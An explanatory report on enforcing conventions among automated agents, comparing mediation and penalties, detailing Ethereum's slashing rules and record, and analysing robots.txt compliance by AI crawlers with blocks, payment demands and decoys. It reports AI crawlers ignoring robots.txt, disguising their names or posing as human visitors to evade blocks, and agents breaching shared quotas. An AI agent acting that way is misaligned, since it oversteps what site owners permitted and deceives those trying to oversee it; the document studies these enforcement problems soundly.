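A mediator's fee of up to 1.2 units is worth paying if partners defect in 40% of trades, but the fee must be below 0.06 if they defect in only 2%. A mediator has to handle every trade it protects, while a penalty system has to act mostly when there is a breach. Mediation therefore suits markets with many unreliable strangers, while penalties suit markets where a credible threat already keeps breaches rare.

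Mediation also needs a transaction that one party can hold until both sides have delivered. An exchange of goods has this form, but the use of a shared pool doesn't. When an agent exceeds its quota, the users it harms have no deal with it and therefore nothing to withhold. Refusing to trade with the violator doesn't help them either, because it can keep drawing on the pool. Restitution is useful in these cases if the operators can find the breach quickly and recover what the agent took. Otherwise, they have to rely on penalties.

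The operators of the quota could still use part of the idea by issuing each agent tickets for its allowance, each valid for one request at one named host. A host can check such a ticket without knowing what other hosts have served. Agents that chose this arrangement would get faster service, and hosts would refuse any request they sent without a ticket. These agents could not then breach the quota, so the operators would no longer need to inspect them.

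The remaining agents would be easier to deter. Suppose there are 100 agents and the operators can make five inspections a round. If they spread these over all the agents, each has a 5% chance of being inspected, below the 25% needed for a fine of 12 units to deter it. If 80 agents accept tickets, the operators can use all five inspections on the other 20, who then each have a 25% chance.

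## Penalties in deployed networks: blockchains and web crawlers

Experiments with language models usually end after a few dozen rounds, but two public networks have much longer records. Both depend on software from many owners following a convention. The blockchain Ethereum has automatically charged published penalties since December 2020. Website owners have used a file called robots.txt since the 1990s to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages, and for most of that time nothing happened to visitors that ignored it.

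### Deposits and contradictory votes

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Ethereum's computers agree on the record through proof of stake. To take part, a person deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, and runs a program called a validator. In each twelve-second slot, one validator proposes a block of new transactions and others vote on which block is the latest. The convention is that a validator never contradicts itself.

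A validator can have a reason to break it. If the record splits into two versions, a validator that votes for both is on the winning side whichever survives. If many validators did this, the network might never settle on one version. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online handbook by Benjamin Edgington, calls this the "nothing at stake" problem and lists the breaches that Ethereum punishes:

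- proposing two different blocks for the same slot
- casting two different votes for the same checkpoint, a block that the network uses as a reference point
- casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one (each vote links an older checkpoint to a newer one, so a vote linking checkpoint 2 to 5 contradicts one linking 3 to 4)

Each breach leaves two contradictory messages signed by the same validator. Anyone who has both can prove the breach, and every computer on the network can check the proof. False alarms are therefore almost impossible, whereas the operators of the quota flag 2% of compliant agents. Ethereum can also publish its exact trigger, because there is no threshold for validators to stay just under.

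Someone still has to find the two messages. Ethereum's designers planned a reward for the finder, but eth2book explains that the validator proposing the next block can copy the finder's report, so the proposer now gets the whole reward. Finders therefore work unpaid, which is a case of second-order free-riding, but enforcement still works because one volunteer is enough. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that the network identified 81% of the recorded breaches within ten slots, or two minutes.

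### What a breach costs

The network's response is called slashing. It starts when a proposer puts the evidence in a block, and it has four parts:

1. The network immediately deducts an initial charge from the validator's deposit.
2. It puts the validator in the queue to leave, and the owner cannot withdraw the rest of the deposit for about 36 days.
3. During those days, it charges the validator as if it were missing all its votes, even if it is still running.
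4. After about 18 days, it deducts a second charge that depends on how much other stake it slashed in the 18 days before and after.

The initial charge on a 32 ETH deposit had risen from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The 2025 Pectra upgrade lowered it. Pectra let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH instead of 32, so the old charge of 1/32 would have taken 64 ETH from the largest validators for one mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* considered charges that rise more slowly than the deposit, and its two preferred formulas would have taken about 10 or 25 ETH from those validators. The final rules, in Ethereum's *Electra* specification, take 1/4096 of the deposit, which is 0.5 ETH for the largest validators and 0.0078 ETH for one with 32 ETH. The reward for reporting a breach is now also 1/4096 of the deposit, so an operator that happened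 to propose the next block could report its own validator and recover the initial charge, but not its other losses.

The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that one more upgrade, Fusaka, followed in December 2025, and that developers had not yet set a main network date for the next one.

The second charge is

min(B, 3SB/T)

where B is the validator's deposit, S is all the stake slashed during the 36-day window, and T is the total stake in the network. The factor of 3 comes from the attack that the designers feared most. To finalise a version of the record, validators holding two thirds of the stake must vote for it. Two conflicting versions would need four thirds between them, so validators with at least one third of the stake must have voted for both. If the network slashes a third of the stake, 3S/T equals 1 and each of those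 validators loses its whole deposit.

The charge for missed votes falls as the total stake grows. eth2book gives 0.083 ETH for 500,000 validators, and *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum*, by Kiln, a company that runs validators, gives 0.072 ETH for 660,000. Both figures fit a charge inversely proportional to the square root of the total stake. *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*, from the cryptocurrency news site CryptoNinjas, puts the total stake at about 38.6 million ETH, which makes the charge about 0.053 ETH today. The table shows what a validator with 32 ETH would lose. Its second and third rows use the largest incident so far and the number of validators that the exchange Binance runs, both from Rated's *Slashings*, a public dashboard.

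| Validators slashed together | Second charge (ETH) | Total loss per validator (ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.06 |
| 77 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 76,780 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| A third of all stake | 32 | 32 |

An isolated breach therefore costs about 0.2% of the deposit, most of it for missed votes. An honest validator would lose about as much by being offline for six weeks. Before Pectra, the 1 ETH charge made a single breach as expensive as two years offline.

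An attack that finalised two conflicting versions of the chain would cost the attackers at least 12.9 million ETH. An operator can't reduce the second charge by splitting its deposit among several validators. If 64 validators with 32 ETH each fail together, their second charges add up to about 0.33 ETH, the same as for one validator with 2,048 ETH. Ethereum avoids a weakness of penalties based on an agent's record, which a developer can escape by registering many agents.

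The network can collect all these charges because it already holds the deposits. But it can never take more than a validator's deposit, so a validator that could gain more than 32 ETH from a single breach may still find the breach worthwhile.

### A record made up mostly of mistakes

Up to 15 May 2023, *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* counted 248 slashings, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory blocks. By June 2026, Rated's dashboard showed 573 slashed validators in 151 separate incidents, in a network with more than 900,000 active validators. It also breaks down the total by the size of the operator:

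| Validators run by the operator | Slashed, all time | Last two years | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 243 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Individuals staking on their own | 227 | 62 | 26 |
| Total | 573 | 142 | 92 |

Almost none of these cases seem to have been attacks. According to eth2book, all but one of the slashings appear to have happened because an operator ran the same validator on two computers at once, perhaps as a backup, and the two copies voted differently. The exception was a proposer that attacked a relay, an intermediary that passes finished blocks to proposers. The chapter still gives the penalty amounts from before the Pectra upgrade, so its count may leave out recent cases, but the largest recent case looks similar. In September 2025 the network slashed about 40 validators in one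 day, most of them connected to the operator Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. Unlock Blockchain traced the breaches to routine maintenance at Ankr and to a migration at another operator, Allnodes, that accidentally created duplicates.

Unlock Blockchain also says each validator lost about 0.3 ETH, but a validator with 32 ETH would have lost only about 0.07 ETH under the new rules. CryptoSlate attributes the 0.3 ETH loss to a single validator. An initial charge of 0.3 ETH corresponds to a deposit of about 1,200 ETH, so that validator's deposit may have been unusually large.

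The trigger proves that a validator signed two contradictory messages, but not why. Edgington has argued for abolishing the initial charge, which he thinks is unduly harsh because it has mainly hit small stakers who set up their machines badly. He also notes that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin defended the penalty for contradictory blocks as a way to discourage people from running a main and a backup computer at the same time. A penalty for accidents can make operators more careful, and it would do the same for the deployers of agents under the quota. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 of the slashings, but for only one in the last two years. The penalties may have made them more careful, or they may have fixed their procedures because the failures were embarrassing and would have worried their customers even without a penalty.

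It is even harder to tell how many deliberate breaches the penalties prevented. Standard validator software never signs contradictory messages when it works properly, so most owners comply just by installing it. Someone who considered an attack and decided against it leaves no trace. The severe part of the penalty has also never been tested in practice, since the largest incident involved less than 0.01% of total stake.

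The Pectra upgrade in May 2025 cut the loss from an isolated breach from about 1.05 to 0.06 ETH, which provides a rough check on whether operators respond to the initial penalty. If they had been weighing it against some gain, breaches should have become more common after the cut. Rated recorded 50 slashed validators in the year to June 2025, which was almost entirely before the upgrade, and 92 in the following year. But about 40 of the 92 came from the September incident, and without them the two years are nearly equal. This fits the view that the breaches were mistakes. It is weak evidence about attackers, who would also have to consider the second penalty.

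The quota's operators could copy Ethereum's trigger. Each agent would have to sign its requests and number them from 1 to 100, and hosts would reject any higher number. To send a 101st request, an agent would have to reuse a number at a different host. The two hosts would then hold different signed requests with the same number, which together prove the breach. False alarms would nearly disappear, and if all the hosts compared their logs, the detection rate would approach 100%. Taking back the gain from a breach would then be almost enough to deter it. As with Ethereum, though, a developer who accidentally ran two copies of an agent would look exactly like one who cheated.

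### A convention without a penalty

A website's operator can use a robots.txt file to list pages that crawlers, programs that collect web pages, should not visit. The rules can apply to all crawlers or only to those named in the file. Crawlers are supposed to read the file before visiting other pages. The format became an internet standard in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary, and a server will normally send a page to a crawler that ignores the file.

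For years, site owners and search engines both gained, because search engines copied pages and sent visitors in return. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises an earlier survey of more than 7,500 websites, which found that site owners allowed popular search crawlers more often than others. Companies that collect text to train AI models, or to answer questions directly, send fewer visitors in exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared above the results and in 15% when none did. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear more often for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. If visits do fall, site owners have less reason to admit crawlers, but the crawlers' owners want the pages as much as before.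 A norm that was close to self-enforcing then becomes one that crawler owners gain by breaking.

Site owners responded by adding restrictions. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost none to covering more than 5% of the text in the collections studied, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 12.7% of the leading sites it surveyed prohibited AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% barred all bots. Many owners who barred all bots may have had no particular view on AI, so an AI crawler that breaks their rule does not necessarily do what they wanted to prevent.

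### How often crawlers ignore the file

Most of the recent figures come from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites and so benefits if publishers believe that bots ignore robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* covers the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* covers the first half of 2026.

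| Period | What TollBit counted | Share that ignored robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Requests by AI bots | 13% |
| October to December 2025 | Pages scraped by AI bots | 30% |
| January to June 2026 | AI page-fetching agents on European sites with prohibitions | 15% |

The last figure counts agents on European sites rather than requests, so it does not show that compliance improved. *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that agents varied widely around this average. Some reached forbidden pages on about half the sites that named them, and others on fewer than 15%.

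TollBit says the rate had quadrupled from 3.3% by the second quarter of 2025, but this rise is also ambiguous because site owners were adding prohibitions at the same time. Suppose that 30% of requests always come from crawlers that never read the file. If 11% of pages are off limits, about 3.3% of all requests break a rule. If owners extend prohibitions to 44% of pages, the share rises to about 13% without any crawler changing its behaviour. To measure compliance, TollBit would need to follow the same crawlers on pages whose rules stayed the same.

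Academic studies suggest better compliance. *Is Misinformation More Open?* describes one study that found major AI crawlers generally respect the file, and another that found moderate compliance, with some of the violations due to spoofing. Any program can put a well-known crawler's name in its requests, so a company may be blamed for visits it never made. Other programs pose as human visitors and are not counted. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than TollBit's.

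The companies also disagree about which programs the convention covers. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User opens pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed its commitment to follow robots.txt for this program in December 2025, on the grounds that a person had requested the visit. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google states in its documentation that its user-triggered programs generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. TollBit therefore counts a visit by ChatGPT-User to a forbidden page as a breach, but OpenAI may not. Penalties cannot settle this disagreement until site owners and AI companies agree on the rule, or a court or legislature decides it.

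### Blocks, payment demands and decoys

Site owners have begun to add their own enforcement. The simplest method is a block, where the server recognises an AI bot and refuses to send the page. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting such bots rose 336% in a year. A block is a form of regimentation if the site can identify every bot. In practice, many sites rely at least partly on the name the bot gives. A block based on that name stops only crawlers that identify themselves honestly, and gives the rest a reason to keep lying. This error is more harmful than an ordinary false alarm because a crawler exposes itself to the penalty by telling the truth.

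Instead of refusing a crawler, a server can offer the page for a fee. Visits to TollBit's paywall for bots rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but this counts bots that were shown the demand, including any that left without paying. A crawler owner who compares costs will pay only if the fee is lower than the cost of getting the page another way. If disguising a request as a human visit costs 0.2 cents, few owners will pay a one-cent fee. Better detection of disguised bots therefore lets a site charge more. *terms.txt* proposes a standard file in which sites would state their conditions for consent and payment, since robots.txt can express only a preference. Agreement on terms would make it easier to pay, but a crawler that the site could not detect could still ignore the new file.

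A crawler can detect a block or a payment demand because it receives an error or a price, but a decoy page gives no such signal. The site owner forbids the page in robots.txt and links to it in a way that human visitors do not see, so a program that opens it has almost certainly ignored the file. The server can then send the program worthless text and links to more decoys, and record its address for later blocking. This trigger works whatever name the crawler gives, and a crawler that follows the rules never reaches it.

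How well decoys deter depends on how much they hurt. Suppose a real page is worth g to the crawler's owner, a decoy costs them c, and a share x of the forbidden pages they open are decoys. Ignoring the file does not pay if

xc ≥ (1 − x)g, which means x ≥ g/(g + c)

If a decoy only wastes bandwidth worth a tenth as much to the crawler as a real page, at least 91% of the pages have to be decoys to deter the crawler. If the decoy's text spoils a training collection and does nine times as much harm as a real page does good, 10% is enough. A program can generate endless decoys, so a site may be able to reach even 91% for a crawler that follows every link, but the site has to pay to serve them.

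A site owner who wants deterrence could announce that some of the pages forbidden in robots.txt are decoys, without revealing which ones. This would give a careful crawler operator a reason to obey the whole file, without helping a careless one find the real pages. An owner who mainly wants to collect crawlers' addresses for a block list may prefer to say nothing.

TollBit sells enforcement, and its numbers measure how much of it sites carry out. They do not measure whether any crawler started to comply. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning similar sites to use a block, a payment demand, decoys or robots.txt alone, then counting later requests for forbidden pages in the server logs. They would need to identify bots by behaviour as well as by name, because a bot that had only changed how it identified itself could otherwise appear to have complied.

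### Enforcement on agent platforms

Programs such as ChatGPT-User already act for language models, so the dispute over robots.txt partly shows how companies deploy such agents when the penalty is weak. A platform where many agents trade or work together could produce better evidence, because it can require identities and deposits as Ethereum does. It is unclear whether any such platform has published results of its enforcement. Reid and colleagues' proposed controls depend on methods for evaluating groups of agents and standards for identifying them, both of which they list as gaps.

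A count of penalties alone does not show what share of breaches a platform detects. Suppose a platform penalises 40 breaches in a month. If it also audits a random 1% of all transactions, without using those audits to impose penalties, and finds two breaches, there were probably about 200 in total and its detection rate is around 20%. An estimate based on only two breaches is very rough, so a larger audit would be worthwhile. The platform could then raise the penalty for a random half of its deployers and compare breaches in the two halves. Ethereum cannot run this test because every validator is subject to the same rules.
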